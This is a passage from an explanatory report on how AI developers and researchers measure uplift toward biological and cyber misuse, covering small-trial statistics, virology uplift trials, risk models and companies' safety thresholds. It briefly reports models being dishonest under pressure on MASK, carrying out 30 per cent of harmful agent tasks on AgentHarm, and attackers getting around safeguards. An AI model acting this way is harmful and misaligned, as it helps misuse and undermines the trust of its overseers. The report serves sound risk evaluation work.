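Small groups cause trouble even when the outcome is a simple success or failure. Imagine that four of ten people succeed with a model and one of ten succeeds without it. The ratio is 4. To find its uncertainty, statisticians work with its natural logarithm, whose standard error is

√(1/4 − 1/10 + 1/1 − 1/10) = 1.02

Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.5 to 30, so the result is compatible with a model that halves people's chances of success and with one that multiplies them by 30. If the model had no effect and five of the twenty people were going to succeed regardless, chance would put at least four of those five in the assisted group about 15 per cent of the time. With 100 people per group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to 2.1 to 7.5.

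A trial with no successes can also leave a substantial success rate possible. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n people all fail is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so if nobody succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. For ten people, the approximation gives 30 per cent and the exact figure is 26 per cent. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one person in a hundred would succeed, a developer would need about 300 participants, all of whom failed.

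Trials need even more people to detect a change in a rare success. A trial needs about 770 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1 to 3 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It needs only about 40 per group to detect a rise from 30 to 60 per cent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5 per cent for new causal claims, which would raise the 770 to about 1,300.

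This explains why developers grade plans with a rubric. Partial credit produces a usable score from every participant, even when nobody finishes the task, so it yields more information from ten people. But someone then has to decide how to interpret a score of 63 per cent.

### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic's *System Card* (November 2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a harder trial, meant to test whether the model was approaching a higher threshold, at which it could substantially help a state weapons programme of moderate means. PhD-level experts had four days to write a step-by-step protocol for recreating a challenging virus. Anthropic registered two warning signs in advance: a ratio above 2, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18.

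Experts with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.8 per cent on average, 1.97 times the score of the internet-only group, and made 5.8 critical failures. The internet-only group therefore scored about 34 per cent, and one more percentage point for the assisted group would have triggered the warning. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, but conceded that the evidence was less clear than it would have liked.

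In an earlier trial of the same kind, experts with Claude Opus 4 scored 49.8 per cent, a ratio of 1.82. Both they and the comparison group had two days instead of four. In the later trial the ratio was only slightly higher, at 1.97, but the difference had grown from about 22 points to about 33. The extra time helped the comparison group too, and a higher baseline holds the ratio down, so the ratio alone shows little of the change. Some of the change may be due to the longer trial, however, since people with more time can also get more out of a model.

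By April 2026, Anthropic had dropped the ratio and considered a result notable only if assisted participants averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it reported a new round of the virology trial with 6 people in the internet group, 10 using Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 using Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures.

That average would have counted as a warning sign under the November threshold of 4.5. Anthropic had said that it might update its thresholds, and it had described the old ones as highly conservative because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. It also assigned the new trial to the risk from known weapons, for which it applied strong safeguards to Mythos Preview regardless, so the change did not leave a dangerous model unprotected. But a developer that can change its threshold between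 models has a freedom that a drug company using the same 0.09 for every report does not, and a reader who saw only the April card would not know that the model had crossed the earlier threshold.

The same results show how noisy averages from such small groups are. Participants with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, about one more than those who had used the older Opus 4.5, whose average Anthropic gave as 5.6 in April and 5.8 in November. The newer model may have been worse at this task, or the difference may have been chance. The schedule may also have hurt the newer group, which had the same 16 working hours but over three days instead of four.

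Anthropic also asked ten PhD-level biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. It would have considered even one plan notable if graders found it both credible and substantially improved by the model, but none met both criteria. Zero out of ten is still consistent with a true rate as high as about one in four. The card also describes no comparison group, so the graders had to judge how much of each plan came from the model.

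### Novices at a computer

Two studies published in February 2026 measured uplift in people with little experience of biology, and reached very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used eight sets of security-relevant biology problems that people could solve at a computer. Most of the researchers came from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems, and the assisted group could use several leading models and compare the models' answers.

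Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent with models, a large effect, with a difference of 12 points and a ratio of about 3.4. The paper's summary says that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The assisted novices beat experts using only the internet on three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had results from such experts.

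The study's design was weaker than the interval suggests. Ten people without scientific training answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without models in a fixed order. The results for those questions depend heavily on these ten people's habits, however many questions they answered. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the longer tasks, usually one each, and were randomly assigned to work either with or without models.

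In one set the models made no difference. Novices scored 58 per cent without them and 53 per cent with them on a long virology problem. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the published paper on which the problem was based, and had accidentally left out part of the instructions. They think that providing the paper made the task a test of reading rather than of searching for information. If they are right, much of the uplift on such tasks comes from finding the right source, and it disappears when people already have that source. A real attacker's baseline would then depend on whether they could find the paper by themselves.

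### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of uplift in a laboratory rather than on a computer. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups had internet access, and one group, of 77 people, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone, without being taught the techniques, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

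The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The model group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but other results suggest that models may have helped. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The ratio is only about 1.25, but the difference is 13.5 percentage points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also got further through the steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing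 how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

The trial was large for the field but still too small. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates that actually occurred, they calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

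The laboratory result does count against a very large effect. Participants could use the Claude Opus 4 series, which had produced a ratio of 2.53 on written plans. The comparison is rough, because the two trials had different participants and tasks, and laboratory participants could choose among many models. But it supports Anthropic's view that a written plan is a weak proxy for carrying one out. The laboratory work was also a proxy, because Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one continuous project.

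Estimating real-world risk from such a result requires further assumptions. For example, forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future study found fivefold uplift.

### Why the models helped so little

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better models may not change the result much.

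Records from one of the tasks suggest that many participants failed because they used the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 people in the model group requested the correct materials but only 12 completed the task, which seemed to point to a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that many participants had requested both correct and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage was 12 out of 29 (41 per cent), not 12 out of 56 (21 per cent).

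The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. This weakens the case that lack of practical skill explains the result, but it doesn't prove that a new trial would find a large uplift. The people who picked the right materials may also have been better with their hands, so the others might have failed even with better advice. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. They also work at SecureBio, so their view is not independent. The University of Virginia has a $3.4 million grant to study how closely benchmark scores track real laboratory ability, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026).

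Participants also did not make full use of the models. In the Active Site trial, 40 per cent of the people with models never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could interpret images. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 49 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the novices using them. Anthropic found a smaller gap with Mythos Preview, which averaged 4.0 critical failures when it wrote protocols on its own and 4.3 when biologists used it.

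An uplift trial therefore measures the model and its users together. This is appropriate if the feared attacker is an ordinary person with a few weeks to spare. But the result is a poor upper limit on what someone could achieve with a year to learn how to use the model, or by letting it do the planning. However, Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how heavily people used the models and whether they completed the cell culture task in the laboratory, so practice in prompting may matter less than it seems.

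### Trials with the safeguards off

Anthropic removed the safeguards from the models in its trials, and those in the Active Site trial ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. A developer that wants to know how strong its safeguards need to be must first find out what the model could do without them. The trials therefore measure what someone could do with a stolen copy, or after defeating the safeguards, and will usually overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the released product. Like the 1/k risk in disclosure control, the result has to be combined with the chance that an attacker steals the model or defeats its safeguards.

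Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards of commercial models in place and report that 89.6 per cent of participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming those safeguards. In their summary, they write that most participants "reported little difficulty", which is a stronger claim, because someone who never mentions safeguards may never have encountered one. Many of the questions were ones a biology student might reasonably ask. The finding is a good reason to doubt that safeguards in mid-2025 stopped much dual-use work, but it does not measure how often they would have stopped an open request for help with a weapon.

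### Results that age before publication

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to a post by one of the trial's two senior authors for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. By June 2026, Anthropic thought its Mythos 5 model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The trial's participants had much the same background, but they used models more than a year older.

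An expert in disclosure control can count the groups in a file again on the day it is released, but an AI developer has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it, too little time for an eight-week trial. The METR post says nobody can run such a trial for every model, and proposes a large one about every six months to check whether the quicker automated tests still predict what people can do. Skilled staff are harder to find than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million estimated for one widely used set of biology questions, and most of the trial's cost was fixed, so adding another model would cost fairly little. Trials of whether AI helps teams of experts design something new would be even harder to run.

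The proposal also depends on being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds more uplift than the automated tests predicted, a company that runs the model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards the same week, but it cannot do this once it has published the model's weights, because anyone may already have a copy.

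## From measured uplift to a limit on expected harm

A trial can measure how much a model improves people's results at a task. To estimate the risk from that uplift, a developer also has to know how many people will try to cause harm, how likely they are to succeed without the model, whether safeguards will stop them, and how much harm a success would do. Tests of the model don't provide most of these figures, but the decision whether to release it can depend on them.

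### The steps between uplift and harm

The number of attackers, multiplied by the attempts each of them makes in a year, gives the number of attempts per year. Multiplying that by the chance that an attempt succeeds gives the expected number of successful attacks. Multiplying again by the average harm of a success gives the expected harm. If a model changes only the chance of success, then

added attacks per year = attempts per year × chance of success without the model × (uplift − 1) × access

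Uplift here is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. Access is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the model's full help despite its safeguards.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers worldwide make two serious attempts a year to cause a certain kind of disaster, and each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. That gives 0.002 disasters a year, or one every 500 years. A new model without safeguards triples the chance of success, so the rate rises to 0.006, an increase of 0.004. If a regulator allows an increase of at most 0.001, the model fails. But if attackers make only a tenth as many attempts, the same model adds 0.0004 disasters a year and passes.

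| Attempts a year | Uplift | Access | Added disasters a year | Limit of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 100% | 0.004 | Exceeded |
| 0.2 | 3 | 100% | 0.0004 | Met |
| 2 | 3 | 20% | 0.0008 | Met |
| 0.2, rising to 0.6 | 3 | 100% | 0.0016 | Exceeded |

The first two rows describe the same model, so every test of it would give the same result. The verdict changes because of the number of attempts, which no model test measures. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence on how many people want to misuse them and how capable those people are.

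Even governments may not know enough, because serious attempts are rare. If a government could detect every attempt and had seen none in five years, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 a year at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate the model would add 0.0012 disasters a year and exceed the limit. High and low estimates of the rate also do not cancel out. A regulator who thinks 2 and 0.2 attempts a year are equally likely should use the average, 1.1, at which the model adds 0.0022 disasters a year.

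The third row shows the effect of safeguards that stop four in five attackers from getting the model's help. The developer has to estimate this share from attempts to defeat the safeguards and from the security of the model's weights. If the developer publishes the weights, close to 100 per cent of attackers can get the model's help.

In the last row, some people who would not otherwise have tried decide that an attack is within their reach. Attempts rise from 0.2 to 0.6 a year, and the expected number of disasters rises from 0.0002 to 0.0018. Trials cannot detect the increase in attempts, because the researchers decide how many people attempt the task.

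The size of the harm is just as hard to estimate. Suppose that 99 successful attacks in 100 kill ten people each and the other one kills a million. The average is about 10,000 deaths per attack, although no attack kills close to that many, and almost all of that average depends on a guess about the rarest case.

### Working back from harm to uplift

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies derive capability thresholds from a limit on harm. To do this, a company needs a risk model, which describes how an AI model's capabilities could lead to harm.

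In the invented example, the map is a single line, so the company can solve the formula for uplift. With full access, the highest acceptable uplift is 1 + 0.001/(attempts × chance of success). Two attempts a year give a threshold of 1.5, and 0.2 attempts a year give a threshold of 6. The company can then test its models against the threshold without re-estimating the number of attackers each time. Under the same invented limit, a threshold of 2.8, the ratio Anthropic once used, would be right if attackers succeeded about 0.00056 times a year without the model.

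This approach has two advantages over setting capability thresholds directly. A company can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for biology and for hacking, so it is less likely to accidentally be strict about one and lax about the other. The company also has to choose the limit before it sees how risky its new model is, when it has less reason to call that risk acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues took the idea partly from the US nuclear regulator, which uses safety goals to decide what new general requirements power plants must meet. They reviewed practice in several industries but did not survey experts about AI. They propose no figure for any AI risk, and they want the limit to inform decisions without settling them. For example, a company whose estimate exceeds the limit could have to notify its board or a regulator, or test more thoroughly.

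### Limits borrowed from other industries

A company or regulator that wants a figure could look at how other industries chose theirs. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have mainly set limits by studying the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, by copying other industries, or by weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied, much as experts in disclosure control took their limits from older rules about small counts. That may be why many regulators limit one person's risk of death to the same figure, one in a million per year.

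Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, a probability above one in 10,000 per year is unacceptable under British rules on transporting dangerous substances, and one below one in a million is acceptable. Under Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels, the same two levels are one in a billion and one in 100 billion. If each disaster in the invented example killed 1,000 people, the limit of 0.001 a year would be ten times the British threshold for unacceptable risk and a million times the Swiss one. Even the release that passed, which added 0.0004, would be unacceptable in both countries.

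Some regulators are deliberately stricter about larger accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is 10^-5/N² per year, so each tenfold rise in deaths cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold. This allows a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills ten people, and a one in a billion chance of one that kills a thousand. If a regulator applied the same formula to an engineered pandemic that killed a million people, the limit would be 10^-15 per year, and no method of estimating AI risk could establish whether a model met it.

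The borrowed limits also depend on choices that make less sense for AI. Aviation regulators count risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators count it per reactor-year. One US nuclear limit covers people within a mile of the plant and another covers people within 50 miles. No such radius applies to an AI model, since people can misuse it anywhere. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit on risk over twelve months would fit the business year, but they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a one-year limit could miss the harm.

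### Asking experts for the missing numbers

The fullest attempt at the whole calculation comes from the research group SaferAI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes a year, the chance of success and the damage in dollars. They took the figures for a world without useful AI from incident data, case studies and industry reports. They then asked how each figure would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks in two hacking benchmarks.

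They split an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and assumed that an attacker must complete every step, so small improvements multiply. If each of five steps has a 50 per cent chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 3.1 per cent of the time. If a model raises each step to 60 per cent, the attack succeeds 7.8 per cent of the time, an uplift of 2.5. Errors multiply in the same way, so an expert who is slightly too optimistic about every step will be far too optimistic about the whole attack.

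Murray and colleagues put these questions to human experts for only one of the nine models, the one covering ransomware attacks on small firms. Of the 43 specialists they approached, nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again, a procedure known as a Delphi study. A computer repeatedly drew random values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them together, which gave a distribution of yearly losses instead of a single figure.

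The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. Their disagreement about the first three grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. The difference is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. Still, the experts were least certain about the kind of quantity that determined the result in the invented example. Their estimates of total loss were also so skewed that the average was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes.

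A few answers suggest that the experts' task was too hard. One expert estimated that a quantity with AI would be a third of its value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the value without AI. Another gave the same answer regardless of how difficult the benchmark task was.

For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts. On the ransomware model, where they could compare simulated and human experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70 per cent, and the increase in total risk implied by the human estimates could be more than ten times as large. The results for the eight models may therefore be far too low.

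In two of these eight, estimated risk fell when attackers used the leading AI models of late 2025. The simulated experts' explanation was that unreliable tools might hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower than those in the baseline data, which lowered the averages. Some of the apparent fall therefore comes from this difference in how uncertainty was described rather than from AI.

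No single factor, including chance of success, was the main cause of the increase across the nine models. If that is right, a trial that measures only success will miss much of the danger. However, Murray and colleagues assumed that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI model, because determined attackers can still get around safeguards, and they left out improvements in defence. Both choices tend to overstate the risk from a well-protected model. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

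Biology has less data than cybercrime, so forecasts there rely even more on judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected a fivefold uplift to only double the risk of an outbreak. They may have assumed that the uplift applies to a quarter of the existing risk (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2), with the rest coming from laboratory accidents and from experts who need no help. Or they may have doubted that success in a study would carry over to a real attack. A developer would want to know which, because a better trial could settle whether success carries over but not how much of the risk the uplift applies to. Asking about each step separately, as Murray and colleagues did, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

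### Adding defenders to the calculation

A simple multiplication leaves out the people trying to stop the attack. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose Bayesian networks as a way to include them. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. When new evidence changes one variable, software recalculates the others. (Murray and colleagues also wrote their models in this form, but without detailed variables for defence.)

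Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, shows why defence matters. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which 54 per cent of people clicked on a link in an AI-written message, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. If an email filter stopped 90 per cent of malicious messages, ordinary phishing would succeed 1.2 per cent of the time and AI phishing 5.4 per cent. Heiding and colleagues also found that an AI model detected 97.25 per cent of phishing messages. A filter that good would reduce the success rate of AI phishing to 1.5 per cent, so most of the uplift would disappear if defenders used AI too.

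An analyst can also use a network to reason backwards. Suppose AI writes a fifth of phishing messages and every message, whoever wrote it, reaches its target. AI messages then account for 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.108 clicks per message sent, and the others for 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096. If someone has clicked, the chance that AI wrote the message is 0.108/0.204, or 53 per cent. Analysts could use calculations like this to revise their estimates as reports of real attacks come in.

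Jackson and colleagues would build such networks from benchmark results, attempts to misuse models, records of past attacks and expert opinion. They suggest using established methods to question experts, and would treat each answer as equivalent to a small amount of data, with more weight for more confident experts. The output could be the probability that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. So far they have published only an illustration, without questioning a panel of experts or estimating an overall risk, so they have no spread of answers to compare with SaferAI's.

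Their approach also requires many probabilities. If a variable has four possible states and depends on three others with four states each, someone has to supply 64 sets of probabilities for that variable alone. Jackson and colleagues accept that there may not be enough data and that a network needs regular maintenance as attackers change their methods. For a danger like bioterrorism, with very few past cases, most of those probabilities would be guesses.

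### Added risk and total risk

The limit in the invented example applied to marginal risk, the increase over a stated baseline. Total risk is the whole rate, which was 0.006 disasters a year in the first row of the table. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit marginal risk where AI makes an existing danger worse. If the existing risk exceeded a limit on total risk, no company could release any model, even one that added no risk. For a danger that only AI creates, such as a system that escapes human control, the baseline is zero, so marginal and total risk are the same.

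They also want the limit to apply to the absolute increase, because a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths.

A limit on marginal risk has the same weakness as uplift measured against the previous model. If ten successive models each add 0.0009 disasters a year, every release meets the limit of 0.001, but the total rate rises from 0.002 to 0.011. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing new models with earlier AI can gradually normalise a level of risk that nobody would have accepted at the start.

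The reverse problem arises when companies offer similar models at the same time. Suppose two models are equally capable and either alone would add 0.004 disasters a year. An attacker needs only one of them, so withdrawing just one would not reduce the risk. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds no risk if the other is already available, although the two together have added 0.004 disasters a year. Koessler and colleagues worry about a version of this in which companies also count the models they expect competitors to release, so that each might act recklessly because it expects the others to.

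A limit on the total increase since a fixed date would deal with both problems, but someone would have to divide it among companies. US regulators have combined separate limits for rocket launches. They used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast) and now allow 100 in a million from all three together. The risks from similar AI models are harder to combine because they overlap, and simply adding them would count the same attacker twice. A regulator would also have to decide whether the first company to release a model may use up the whole allowance.

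### Whether a shaky number is worse than none

Koessler and colleagues support numerical limits but say the main argument against them is that the estimates are poor. There are few past incidents to draw on, and researchers understand little about why AI systems fail. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. A company that wanted to release the invented model could assume 0.4 attempts a year instead of 2, report an increase of 0.0008, and pass. No test of the model would contradict that assumption, and the result would look like a measurement. If the company instead said "we judge the risk to be low", readers would at least know it was relying on judgment.

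But a verbal limit depends on the same guesses and leaves them unstated. Jackson and colleagues found that companies' thresholds often rely on words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant" without defining them. Suppose a company decides that tripling an attacker's chance of success is not significant. If it would accept no more than 0.001 added disasters a year, it is assuming, knowingly or not, that attackers make fewer than one attempt every two years. Nobody can challenge that assumption until someone writes it down. Murray and colleagues defend publishing their uncertain figures because other experts can then see exactly where they disagree.

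The reply is a good argument for doing the calculation, but it does not justify letting the result decide a release. A company could instead publish the number of attempts at which its verdict would change. In the example, it would state that the release meets the limit if there are fewer than 0.5 attempts a year. The company would not have to pretend to know the actual number, and an intelligence official could dispute whether it is below 0.5 without understanding the model. The rough calculation is good enough if everyone agrees that the true number is far from 0.5. But if informed people disagree about which side of 0.5 it is on, a more precise-looking estimate will not help.

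The way estimates are collected can also make them harder to manipulate. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking different people about different steps, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it, so that no assessor judges the whole risk. Regulators might still need to make their own estimates.

### Who sets the limit and how benefits count

No calculation can determine how much added danger is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues call this "a societal, not statistical, challenge". People exposed to AI-enabled attacks have mostly not agreed to the risk and have little control over it. Public opinion may also take a long time to change safety standards. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally set the limits, because a company does not bear most of the harm its model may cause. Until regulators do, each company that releases a model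 implicitly chooses a limit.

Whoever sets the limit should do so early. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* follows international standards in treating the choice of criteria as part of planning, before anyone analyses the risk. It also follows safety standards in defining risk as the probability and severity of harm, so benefits do not reduce the estimate. Koessler and colleagues have the regulator consider benefits when setting the limit, and a more useful technology can justify a higher one. If benefits could reduce the risk estimate, a company could offset any high estimate by claiming new benefits, much as a disclosure control expert might loosen a limit after seeing that the data came out too blurred.

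Shipping regulators have tried to quantify benefits using revenue. They calculated airlines' revenue per death and applied the ratio to ships. For example, if airlines earned $10 billion per death, a shipping sector that earned $50 billion could have a limit of five deaths. This method would work badly for AI because revenue does not capture benefits such as scientific discoveries. Revenue also does not show whether the people who benefit are the same people who face the risk.

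Many industries treat the cost of safety measures separately, by setting two levels of risk. Risk above the upper level is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two levels, a company must keep reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further is "grossly disproportionate" to the improvement. Under such a rule, a model that added 0.0004 disasters a year might be below the upper level, but its developer would still have to add a cheap filter that halved the figure.

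The regulator also has to decide which mistake is worse, blocking a safe model or allowing a dangerous one. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety where the harm is severe and irreversible. If estimates could be ten times too low, the regulator would have to require an estimate below 0.0001 to keep the true increase below 0.001. The invented model would then fail in every row of the table.

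## The limits that AI developers and lawmakers have adopted

The leading Western developers, the EU, California and New York have all adopted rules about dangerous AI models, but none of these rules caps expected harm, as a hypothetical limit of 0.001 added disasters a year would. Developers mostly state their limits in words. Where lawmakers use numbers, they define the size of a catastrophe but set no limit on its probability. The most exact limits have been threshold scores on tests, and newer models have exceeded many of them.

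### What counts as too much help

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve developers with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta scored highest, at 22 per cent, on defining a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept. OpenAI scored 16 per cent, xAI 13, and the other nine below 10. None of the twelve stated a tolerance that combined severity with probability, or documented how it had chosen its tolerance. The scores cover only what companies have written down, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its score.

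Several companies have since published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks have "weak teeth" and "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds".

The frameworks leave much open, as their wording on biological and chemical weapons shows. Anthropic's current framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July. Google DeepMind (2025) rewrote its definitions that September, and xAI (2025), which makes the Grok models, dated its framework 30 December.

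| Developer | Help that the framework treats as dangerous | Number attached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | None |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | None |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Uplift causing "additional expected harm at severe scale" | None |
| Meta, 2025 | Ability to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | None |
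| xAI, 2025 | "Substantial assistance" with critical steps | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries |

Google DeepMind's phrase refers to expected harm, the quantity that a risk threshold would limit, but includes no figure for it. Meta's standard is a form of marginal risk, because a model that only matches a rival's cannot uniquely enable anything. The adjectives also mean different things in different documents. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that can give novices "meaningful" help needs stronger safeguards. In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) writes that frontier models can already give "meaningful uplift" to people planning cyberattacks, but it does not use the phrase to set a limit.

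Since April 2026, Google DeepMind's framework has included an earlier stage called Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels start an assessment once a risk becomes significant but before it reaches the critical level. This gives the company more time to prepare, although its staff still have to decide when a risk has become significant.

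Companies are more willing to use numbers for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic would consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI capabilities advanced at double the expected rate for reasons plausibly connected to automated research. OpenAI's figure, which Stelling and colleagues quote, is a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The weapons thresholds have no comparable figures, perhaps because a company can observe how fast its own research is moving but not how many people would succeed in making a biological weapon with its model.

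Anthropic does give a few figures in its threshold for novel weapons. To meet this threshold, a model must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists (for example, one of hundreds) on a team with millions of dollars to spend. The weapon must be capable of harm comparable to or worse than COVID-19's. These figures make the feared scenario clearer, but they don't show how likely it would have to be before Anthropic held back a model.

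### One answer in twenty

Under its December 2025 framework, xAI would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which xAI had written with SecureBio. The framework separately required that models be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

In the formula for added attacks, xAI's 1-in-20 limit applies to access, the share of attempts in which an attacker gets the model's full help. It equals the 0.05 that El Emam and Malin recommend for open data, probably by coincidence. Their figure came from old rules about small counts, and xAI did not explain how it chose its own.

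The protection that a limit of 1 in 20 offers depends on whether the model answers at random or answers only particular questions. If every attempt at a question has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, someone who tries 14 times has a 51 per cent chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95^14). If the model instead always answers the same 5 per cent of questions and never the others, the overall rate is the same, but trying again doesn't help, and anyone who needs one of those answers gets it on the first attempt.

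The limit also covered only restricted questions, so a model could meet it while failing often on other kinds of misuse. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with almost none of the harmful requests in chat, and with at most 2 per cent when users tried to get around its safeguards. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model acting as an agent will carry out harmful tasks, the violation rate was 30 per cent.

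xAI dropped the 1-in-20 rule six months later. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, it commits to weighing the scale and probability of harm and to including a safety margin, but gives no figure for an acceptable risk. The rule had been unusual, since Stelling and colleagues had looked for measurable limits on safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to defeat them, and reported finding none.

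### The pass marks for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic has published more of its pass marks than most developers, so readers can follow them from one model to the next. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described most of its tests as "rule-out" evaluations. These used tasks that a dangerous model should be able to do, so the company could conclude that a model that failed them was below the capability threshold, while a pass was only a warning sign.

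The table compares the biological tests in that card, published in May 2025, with those in the Claude Opus 5 card, published in July 2026.

| Test | Mark in 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Mark in 2026 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on 27 | 17 | No result given | No result given |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above the mark | 22.1% | 59% |
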